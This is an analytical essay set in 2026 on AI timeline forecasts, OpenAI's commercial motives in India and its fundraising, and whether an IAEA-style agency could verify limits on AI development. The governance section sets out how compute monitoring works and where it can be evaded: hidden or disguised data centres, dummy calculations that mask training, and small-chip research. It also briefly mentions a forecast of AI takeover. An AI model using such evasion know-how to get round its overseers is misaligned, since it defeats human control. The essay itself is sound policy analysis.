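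Todd openly describes his own mistakes, which help to explain everyone else's. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts about AI, and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. One mistake was treating scores as if they rose in a straight line. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score can be much closer to a high score than it seems. He also gave too much weight to the slower progress before 2024.

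Todd found that the main group that was too optimistic was leaders of AI companies, and only slightly. Readers would have done well to assume that anything these leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. The same correction to Altman's two years would put early superintelligence between February 2028 and February 2032. But applying Todd's rule to superintelligence is a stretch, because he looked at forecasts over eighteen months, mostly about things that are easy to measure.

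### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast sharply five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. They concluded that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast.

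This shocked them. Three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. It was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whose predictions had been too fast on most other measures.

They then estimated when a SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
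| Extend Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

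The last method uses the group's model, which has settings that nobody knows exactly, such as how quickly research ideas get harder to find. Lifland and colleagues varied these settings to produce many possible histories of AI progress. They kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026, and looked at when a SAR arrived in those. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because in most of the histories they had kept, the speed-up was growing faster than a rise from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold between May and November.

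The projected speed-up depends heavily on the figure for May. If the speed-up rose from 1.2-fold in May to 1.7-fold six months later, the part above normal grew 3.5 times, from 0.2 to 0.7. Two more 3.5-fold increases in that part would give a 9.6-fold speed-up by November 2027. If the May figure was 1.4 instead, the result would be only 3.1-fold. The public has no good way to tell which May figure is closer to the truth.

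The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them start from information about Anthropic, either METR's estimates or the company's own figures. If Anthropic's staff overrate their productivity, or if METR overestimated AI's contribution, several rows of the table are wrong for the same reason. The last row also comes from a model that had just failed badly. Keeping only its rare successful runs is reasonable if the model's settings were wrong, but not if its structure was. Lifland and colleagues discuss several possible explanations for the failure but say they could not reach strong conclusions.

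They still had good reason to shorten their forecast. Lorica notes that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Even the extrapolation that assumes no further help from automation puts a SAR before the end of 2027.

Everyone who wrote the update now expects a SAR in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. They now put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, or about as likely as not. TED-AI is a more demanding milestone than the "early versions" of superintelligence that Altman said may arrive, and 2028 begins slightly before his two years, taken literally, are up.

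Unlike Altman, they have no AI models to sell, but they want the industry to pause, and a short timeline makes that more urgent. They argue that companies are not on track to align a SAR and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one.

### Other forecasters' reactions

Others also brought their forecasts forward that month. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, went furthest, predicting very rapid progress and a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), who collected these reactions in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked,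 if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible.

The most detailed reply was Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He had largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out, but became less comfortable with them as he thought about what they implied.

Tadepalli's sharpest argument concerns the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, who had said in informal polls that AI made them up to twelve times as fast. He had used a figure of seven to explain the company's acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and chips implies that a sevenfold gain in labour makes research 7^0.55, or about 2.9, times as fast. Losing 91% of the chips used for experiments would slow research by about the same factor. A company with such a gain should therefore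 rather lose 91% of those chips, or 98% of its researchers, than give up its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep using the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply the newest AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast and overall AI progress 10 to 12% faster. He thinks the true effect is larger, but not much larger.

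These answers are probably better evidence than the polls, because people had to think about what they would lose. But GPT-5.2 was already a useful research assistant, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever help it gave. The researchers also work at a different company, and few people like to say that a machine is worth more than 40% of their colleagues. The real figure could easily be two or three, a large gain but not enough to explain METR's result without other causes, such as extra chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments makes progress 1.24 times as fast, with no change in AI's help.

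Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason for doubt. Six months earlier, its best public model had looked far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Tadepalli had stopped counting it as a leading lab. Its Gemini 4 models have since caught up on many tests. If better internal AI were already the main driver of progress, a company without it should have fallen further behind. However, Google's unreleased models may still be behind, and using a method already known to work is usually easier than discovering one.

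Tadepalli's most important point is that METR studied whether AI is taking over AI research, but not whether an AI researcher better than any human (SAR) would soon produce an AI that is better at everything (TED-AI). This point would hold even if all of METR's findings were correct. The AI Futures Project treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more of the same kind of research. Many people with longer timelines expect this step to be slow, because other fields need data that nobody can generate inside an AI company.

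Neither side has much direct evidence about that step. A superhuman AI researcher might find ways for models to learn from far fewer examples, as people do, which would make a shortage of data matter less. But some knowledge, such as a drug's long-term effects, has to come from events that take time. Such an AI would probably surpass people in some professions within months and in others much later. That would be enough for an uneven kind of superintelligence, but not for TED-AI.

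Williams offers a more general reason for doubt, which is that people who expect superintelligence soon are predicting the largest and fastest change in human history, and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, who accept that AI is improving quickly but expect its effects to be slower and more uneven. Such caution is sensible, but it probably contributed to the superforecasters' 2.3% estimate. Williams concedes that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive and that the best of them dispute only the speed and scale of the change.

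### Differences of definition and of evidence

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | February 2026 | Early versions of true superintelligence | Perhaps in "a couple of years" |
| Hassabis | February 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 2031 to 2034 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
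| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Less than 50% chance in 2027 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Tadepalli | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Probably not in 2027 |

Some of these forecasts conflict less than they seem. Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" both for an AI that can fully automate AI research and for one that can do every digital task, while Tadepalli uses it for TED-AI. Both could be right if a SAR arrived late in 2027 and took another two years to become good at other work. Altman could also claim success in that case, because he forecast only "early versions".

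The AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz are forecasting the same milestone from mostly the same evidence. Their fairly small disagreement is over how much weight to give a few months of unusual progress at one company.

Hassabis and the AI Futures Project have the widest real disagreement. An AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would have to plan over long periods and work consistently, and it would probably have to learn on the job, so it would have nearly everything Hassabis said was missing. He thought that would take until at least 2031, while the group thinks there is a fair chance of it before 2028. Timing may explain part of the difference, because he gave his estimate nine months before METR's assessment and before AI had settled any famous problem in mathematics. But neither development shows that anyone has solved continual learning.

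## What OpenAI stood to gain in India

Altman came to New Delhi partly to sell. OpenAI announced a set of Indian deals the day before his keynote, and $110 billion of new investment eight days after it. His commercial interest is a good reason to trust his forecast less, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is far off.

### OpenAI's Indian customers in February 2026

OpenAI (2026) counted more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India that month. Only the United States had more, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* (2026), whose count includes free and paying users. OpenAI's report on Indian usage gives a worldwide total of over 800 million, so roughly one user in eight was in India. But only about 7% of Indians used ChatGPT in a given week, so OpenAI had a lot of room to grow.

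Altman said that more than a third of the Indian users were students, and that India was the fastest-growing market for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI was already courting students by August 2025, when it launched a scheme to bring AI to Indian teachers and learners and said that India had more students on ChatGPT than any other country (OpenAI, 2025).

These users brought in little money. That same month OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription costing 399 rupees a month, or about $4.50, according to Neowin's *OpenAI plans to expand more in India*. It then gave the subscription away. Anyone in India who signed up from 4 November 2025 got a year free, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reports. (Bloomberg gives 399 rupees as the price for a whole year, which seems to be a slip.)

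If all 100 million users had paid for Go, OpenAI would have earned about $5.4 billion a year. If one in twenty had paid, it would have earned about $270 million, or 2% of its 2025 revenue. So in February 2026, India mattered to OpenAI mainly because it offered future customers and a large user count to show investors.

### The announcements of 18 February

OpenAI's main partner was the Tata Group, one of India's largest conglomerates. Its subsidiary Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) writes and runs software for companies around the world, and has a data-centre business called HyperVault. OpenAI agreed to become HyperVault's first customer, taking 100 megawatts of capacity at first, which could later expand to 1 gigawatt.

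This is a small start by OpenAI's standards. Nine days later it arranged for Amazon to supply 2 gigawatts, twenty times as much. But running models inside India would let OpenAI serve customers whose data has to stay in the country, and OpenAI mentioned government work in its announcement. Many of the people who make decisions about such work were at the summit.

Tata also planned to give its employees ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies, and TCS intended to standardise its software development on Codex. OpenAI wrote that the rollout would take several years, "starting with hundreds of thousands of TCS employees", but *Tata Group, OpenAI announce partnership to build 100 MW data centre* (Shinde, 2026) and *Tata & OpenAI forge major AI partnership for India* (Knowles, 2026) both report that several thousand Tata employees would get access. OpenAI's "starting with" is hard to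 reconcile with a first group of only a few thousand.

The other announcements were smaller. OpenAI promised to open offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru later in the year, in addition to its New Delhi office. TCS would be the first organisation outside the United States to take part in OpenAI's certification for workplace AI skills. Universities and colleges, including the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi, would share more than 100,000 licences for the education version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also listed recent partnerships with Indian companies such as the payments app PhonePe and the travel site MakeMyTrip.

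### What OpenAI had delivered by late 2026

OpenAI's fastest growth in India was in users. Prabhjeet Singh, whom OpenAI had hired from Uber in June as its first managing director for India, told The Economic Times in November that India had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, and twice as many as in January. He gave no total, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) notes that nobody can calculate one because OpenAI never published the January figure. If that figure was close to 100 million, India would now have nearly 200 million users, or about a sixth of the 1.2 billion worldwide.

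Singh said that the challenge was to turn these users into paying subscribers. The first users' free year of ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November, the day after the newspaper published his interview. Until then, OpenAI could learn little about how many Indians would pay for it. Singh also said that Indian businesses were moving from trials to everyday use, but gave no customer numbers.

The buildings were slower, and in early November 凤凰网's *印度ChatGPT周活跃用户超美国，登顶全球最大市场* (2026) still described both the new offices and the 100 megawatts as plans. The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026) reports that HyperVault secured 264 acres in Hyderabad in September for a campus of up to 1 gigawatt, on which it and its partners expect to spend up to 700 billion rupees. HyperVault will build the campus in phases as customers need it. The report does not name OpenAI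 as a customer, so the first 100 megawatts may be somewhere else.

*AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad* (Hart, 2026) gives a target of 2 June 2028 for the opening. No other report seems to repeat this date, so it may be unreliable. If it is right, and OpenAI's capacity is to be there, OpenAI's Indian data centre would open about four months after the end of Altman's "couple of years", taken literally.

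Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally*, still put the number of education licences at more than 100,000 in September, the figure OpenAI had given in February. OpenAI was also strengthening its sales effort. In October it was working on Hindi voices and trying to win over Indian developers and businesses, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). In November it put Pragya Misra, its first employee in India, in charge of business development there and in the rest of South Asia (Rediff, *Pragya Misra To Lead OpenAI's Business Development In India*, 2026).

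### OpenAI's need for capital

India was a small part of what OpenAI needed. When Altman spoke, OpenAI was raising its largest funding round so far. The next day, Reuters' *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030* (2026) reported that the company was seeking more than $100 billion from investors and preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion.

OpenAI was telling investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030. Fortune (2026) notes that the company had earlier spoken of more than $1.4 trillion in commitments. The larger figure was for "the coming years", with no end date, so OpenAI may not have cut its plans by the full difference.

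The spending plan rested on a forecast of $280 billion in revenue in 2030. Revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, so it would have to grow by about 85% a year for five years. OpenAI was also losing a great deal of money. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives its 2025 spending as $34 billion. Reuters' source gave only $8 billion, which was probably the cash OpenAI used up, net of revenue.

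On 27 February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. By 1 April the round had grown to $122 billion. Capacity's *OpenAI secures $110bn funding round led by Amazon, Nvidia & Softbank* (2026) reports that Amazon was to pay only $15 billion at first. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that the other $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. A forecast cannot meet that condition, but the condition gives OpenAI a large financial reason to announce milestones early, which matters when assessing any claim by the company to have reached one.

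Two of these investors also supply OpenAI, Amazon with cloud services and Nvidia with chips. OpenAI had committed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of Amazon's cloud services and now added $100 billion over eight years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI raises $110B at $730B valuation, expands AWS and Nvidia partnerships* (2026). It will therefore pay Amazon nearly three times what Amazon is investing. Both suppliers benefit if people expect the world's intellectual work to move into data centres.

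OpenAI's position at the end of 2026 was stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

| | Around the time of the keynote | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | Over 800 million | 1.2 billion |
| Annualised revenue | Just over $20 billion | About $50 billion |
| Cash used in the year | Probably $8 billion (2025) | $45 billion (2026, expected) |
| New money sought | Over $100 billion | $20 billion |
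| Valuation before the new money | $730 billion | About $1.25 trillion sought |
| Stock-market listing | In preparation | Planned for 2027 |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (income from a short period, such as a month, scaled up to a year) was 2.5 times its level at the end of 2025, but had been flat for two months and was about 20% below target. It had grown by 50% in the previous quarter. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter, while Anthropic raised $81 billion by going public in November.

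OpenAI was also struggling to raise its $20 billion, even after reducing the amount and the valuation. But a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion, which would last almost three years at the 2026 rate of spending.

### Was the forecast marketing?

There is a fairly good case that the forecast served OpenAI's commercial interests. A hospital or ministry that thinks superintelligence is two years away will want to choose a supplier quickly, and an investor who believes the forecast can accept a plan for twentyfold revenue growth. Altman's claim that most intellectual capacity could soon be inside data centres comes close to describing what OpenAI was asking investors to pay for. Even his first core belief, that wide access to AI is the only fair and safe path, suits a company that wants to sell to everyone.

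The rewards also come before anyone can check the forecast. OpenAI closed its funding round within six weeks of the keynote and plans to list in 2027, while the forecast's two years end in February 2028. Altman had hedged so heavily that he would lose little if he was wrong.

The speech cannot have won the deals OpenAI announced around it. Tata had agreed to its partnership before Altman spoke. The funding round had been under way for months, and 90% of the money came from three companies that could question OpenAI in private and had little need for a keynote. At most, the speech helped OpenAI raise the last $12 billion of the round and win over customers who had not yet decided.

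The forecast was also an odd way to sell some of these products. TCS makes its money from the work of programmers and consultants. Altman was offering it a rollout lasting several years and certificates in AI skills, while saying publicly that AI might soon do intellectual work better than the best people. A customer who took him seriously might wonder why it should train so many staff. Promising steadily better assistants would have been a safer way to sell office software.

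Altman had said similar things elsewhere, for example to a German newspaper in September 2025, but this is limited evidence of his sincerity because investors and customers read newspapers too. The times when he could have gained from a bold claim and held back are better evidence. He played down rumours of AGI in January 2025, and that November OpenAI greatly underestimated the discoveries AI would make in 2026. In December 2026, with revenue flat and a funding round in trouble, he would not make a confident prediction about 2029, although he still used exciting language about the singularity.

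Altman's rivals agreed with him about where AI was heading, but several of them were raising money too. Anthropic was nine months from its own listing when Amodei said that a "country of geniuses" was getting closer. Hassabis also had AI to sell, yet that same week he put even AGI at least five years away, so an interest in selling AI doesn't necessarily lead to a two-year forecast. However, he had less need to impress investors, because he works for Google, which can pay for its research from its advertising profits.

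Forecasters with no models to sell are better sources than either. In February the AI Futures Project expected superintelligence more than a year later than Altman did. Salesmanship may explain part of that gap. Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, which fits a small bias of this kind. By November the group had moved its forecast to slightly earlier than Altman's, using evidence that did not come from him.

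His warning that the world is not prepared is harder to explain as a sales pitch, because it could prompt governments to regulate OpenAI and frighten customers into waiting. But calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and a company as large as OpenAI can afford to follow rules that would ruin a small competitor. The warning is some evidence that he was sincere, but far from proof.

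### Why an interest does not refute the forecast

Suppose a reader gave early superintelligence by February 2028 a 20% chance before hearing the keynote. A neutral expert with inside knowledge might make Altman's forecast 80% of the time if superintelligence were coming by then and 20% of the time if it weren't, so hearing the forecast from that expert should raise the reader's estimate to 50%. A chief executive who is raising money might make the same forecast 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, which should raise the estimate only to 22%.

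Altman's forecast raises the estimated chance of early superintelligence very little. It would lower the estimate only if he were more likely to talk this way when superintelligence was far off, for instance because weak products forced him to make bigger promises. There was little sign of that in February, when OpenAI's revenue had just beaten its own target. His motives also have no bearing on evidence that other people can check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a competitor, and its validity doesn't depend on whether AI executives are honest.

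Someone can also sincerely believe a forecast that serves his interests. A person who believes superintelligence is near has a good reason to start an AI company, and then needs enormous amounts of money for chips. After ten years of raising it, he may find the case for short timelines more convincing than he would have as a professor. That bias would not make him dishonest, and he could still be right.

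### How to tell belief from salesmanship

The most useful evidence would show what Altman and OpenAI do when the forecast works against their interests. Their financial plan already provides a little such evidence. OpenAI projected $280 billion for 2030, less than 0.3% of today's world economy, which seems low for a company that expects to have a system better than any chief executive or scientist by 2028. Competition might push prices down, or customers might be slow to adopt the system. But the simplest explanation is that Altman thought early superintelligence was possible by 2028, and OpenAI did not build its central plan around it.

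An internal memo from December 2026 is harder to interpret. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff to judge projects by "time-discounted revenue", which counts money as worth more the sooner it arrives. He also told them to plan for the next six months instead of the next two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI". People who expect AI to transform everything by 2028 might well plan like this, but so might any company that has missed its sales target and is about to go public. Brockman himself mentioned the coming scrutiny from investors.

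Altman could settle part of the question by giving a probability and a definition, and by using the same ones in private. OpenAI's internal forecasts from February 2026 would be better evidence, if a court case or a leak made them public. The keynote was mostly salesmanship if the company's researchers then gave early superintelligence by 2028 a 5% chance, but Altman was reporting what his company believed if they gave it 40%.

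The listing may reveal some of this. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported the company's first, private filing in June 2026. Before OpenAI can sell shares to the public, it has to publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if the document is seriously misleading. Its lawyers will warn that superintelligence may never arrive, whatever Altman thinks, so that warning will reveal very little. The numbers should be more informative, especially how many years OpenAI expects its chips to stay useful and how long it has committed to renting data centres.

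## Whether an agency modelled on the IAEA could govern superintelligence

In his New Delhi keynote, Altman said that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", according to Digital Watch's transcript. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Altman wanted an AI equivalent to respond quickly to changing circumstances, but he did not say what powers it should have.

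An agency modelled on the IAEA could probably monitor the large data centres where companies train their strongest models. It would struggle to find small, hidden data centres and could do very little about a research idea tested on eight chips. But the biggest obstacle is political, because the United States government rejects global regulation of AI and no agency could work without its participation.

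### How the IAEA works

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them and to let the IAEA check. Each country first declares all its nuclear material and describes the buildings that hold it, then reports every significant change.

The agency checks these reports much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each part of a plant, it calculates:

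material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg should end with 105 kg. If inspectors measure 104.6 kg, then 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement errors and residue in the pipes can explain a gap that small. The agency's benchmark for a serious loss is 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb.

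Inspectors also visit the plants to weigh containers, take samples and put seals on equipment, and they leave cameras running between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists satellite images and environmental sampling, which can reveal undeclared work from a swab of dust.

The IAEA can't punish a country that breaks the rules. Its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or do nothing. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action.

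The best-known failure is North Korea. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, but inspectors' samples suggested it had done more than it admitted. It refused to let them see two undeclared sites, and in April 1993 the board reported it to the Security Council, which asked it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea left the agency in 1994, expelled the remaining inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. (Quartz puts the expulsion before the departure, which seems to be a mistake.)

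IAEA inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within about a year. The country nevertheless had a bomb thirteen years later, because nobody with the power to stop it was willing to accept the consequences of doing so.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so North Korea is the only country that joined, left and built a bomb. Given this record, a 2023 article from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, was too harsh in arguing that the IAEA model had already failed. But even one failure in sixty years may be too many if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could do permanent harm.

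Altman also chose an awkward place to recommend the IAEA, since India opens only part of its nuclear programme to inspectors.

### What countries would declare

| IAEA step | Possible AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declare nuclear material and plants | Declare AI chips, data centres, large training runs and automated research | Some important research needs very few chips |
| Account for the material | Follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre | Companies have already sold millions of chips |
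| Inspect | Station inspectors in data centres, measure power and data traffic, and repeat parts of training runs | Companies and armies want to keep their work secret |
| Refer violations to the Security Council | The same, or cut off power or new chips | The United States and China both have a veto |

Plutonium is heavy and hard to make, and stealing some reduces the owner's stock. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, fits on a drive the size of a phone.

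The usual reply is that a stolen model can't do anything while it sits on a drive. To run a million agents or train a stronger model, the thief needs a large number of chips, which are physical, expensive and fairly easy to trace. This reply is good for those cases but weak for someone who wants a single copy to help design a pathogen. No one can recall a model, either, once its developer has published the file. An agency would therefore have to act before dangerous models got out, and governments would still need defences against those that did.

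New chips would be the easiest thing to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and pointed out how few companies make the essential parts. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow every chip from these factories to a registered building.

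The chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figures, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder probably belongs to smaller companies that investigators could identify, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips, about 5% of the total, would be enough for a hundred hidden data centres with 10,000 chips each.

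### How inspectors could check declared work

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for, because a data centre could switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model within a day.

Inspectors could check a company's account of how it trained a model by repeating part of the training. The company would save copies of the model at regular points during training, along with the data it used. Inspectors would pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them on chips they trusted, and see whether the first copy turned into the second. If the company had lied about the data or the method, the results should differ. Repeating a few random stretches takes far less computing than repeating the whole run.

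This method can't reveal work that the company left out of its declaration, so researchers are looking for signs of such work outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the current into an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Some of the recordings include training hidden inside what a company might declare as ordinary inference. This is a sensible test, but measuring one chip is much easier than monitoring a hall of 100,000 whose owner may run dummy calculations to disguise the pattern.

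Inspectors could also record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. The equipment would have to satisfy both the United States and China, and neither would trust records made by the other's processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to make such records without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from the records whether the computing broke the rules.

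Many of the ideal verification tools don't exist yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often replace them, since inspectors can enter a data centre when software can't prove what it is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such visits as possible today, but they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. In the worst case, inspectors could have the owner switch off the chips and check that they stay off.

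### Finding hidden data centres

An agreement needs a computing threshold above which training runs are banned or need permission. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set an absolute ceiling, but the highest is a thousand times the lowest. The table gives the time a secret data centre would need to reach each ceiling, assuming every chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a fifth of an H100's rated low-precision speed.

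| Hidden chips | Ceiling of 10²⁴ operations | Ceiling of 10²⁵ | Ceiling of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Ten thousand H100s use about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Satellites can usually spot the building because it needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

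Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for finding data centres in satellite images identified every facility above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, as do many ordinary businesses.

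A ceiling of 10²⁷ would therefore be fairly easy to police, because a data centre too small for satellites to spot would need at least eight years to break it. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would be very hard to police, since a company could break it in a month with 1,000 chips. These figures assume that nobody disguises the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that with disguise, even secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips are possible, although the largest would be hard to hide.

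The ceiling would also have to fall over time. A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1945, but better methods keep reducing the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, a ceiling of 10²⁷ would have to drop to 10²⁵ in about four years to keep the same models out of reach.

Both estimates leave out intelligence agencies, which have informers and better satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 chips is based on a single open study, so the true limit may be lower.

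### Checking automated research

To limit recursive self-improvement, an agency would have to monitor research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to do this. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and starts from a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, so he is looking for ways to make a strict ban work.

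He still acknowledges how hard it would be. He cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop around half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large models, so a secret project to build a powerful system eventually needs larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

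Today an agency could focus on the people able to advance the most capable AI. Scher estimates that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them, and inspectors could interview them. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

These methods will work less well as AI takes over the research, because agents are much easier to copy and hide than scientists. But an agency could read everything the agents wrote on declared chips, a level of monitoring few people would tolerate for human researchers. OpenAI already has one AI agent classify its coding agents' sessions, so an inspector could ask for much of the same information.

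The agency would then have to decide what counts as AI research. An AI agent that finds a faster way to multiply matrices may be helping a weather service, an AI company or both. A rule against large training runs avoids most of this problem, which is a good reason to start with one.

### Enforcement between rivals

The IAEA inspects privately owned reactors too, so it matters less than it may seem that private companies lead in AI, while governments ran the first nuclear programmes. The treaty binds the country, which applies it to owners through its own laws. Scher points out that the United States has also kept full-time government inspectors at every one of its nuclear power plants since 1978. Congress could put inspectors inside OpenAI in much the same way.

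An agency modelled on the IAEA would depend on countries letting inspectors in. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries, including the United States and China, to keep nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections only voluntarily. On the same terms, an AI agency could inspect the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, only with their consent. Both could also veto any punishment by the Security Council.

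The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a better precedent for this part of the problem. Each side monitored the other by satellite, and later through inspections, and could start building again if the other cheated. Neither had to rely on a global body to punish a superpower. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly argues that countries may refuse to hold back on AI unless they can check that their rivals are doing the same. This distrust makes an agreement harder to reach and is the reason to include inspections in it.

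Verification between rivals can work without catching every violation. A secret project with 100,000 chips would have about 0.5% of the world's supply, and a rival that discovered it could go back to using millions of chips. This threat would deter most cheating if progress were slow. It would be much less useful if a small project could set off a fast takeoff and become too strong to stop before anyone noticed. Altman's forecast of early superintelligence therefore makes his proposed agency more urgent but less likely to work.

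Countries that make chips could also stop selling them to a country that broke the rules. The United States already restricts sales to China, so it has used up part of that threat. But the restrictions offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests live video tours in which an auditor chooses where the camera goes, and sudden requests for a buyer to send back particular chips. A buyer who had passed them on illegally would have trouble complying. Such checks could later support an international agreement, although they only detect violations and someone would still have to act on them.

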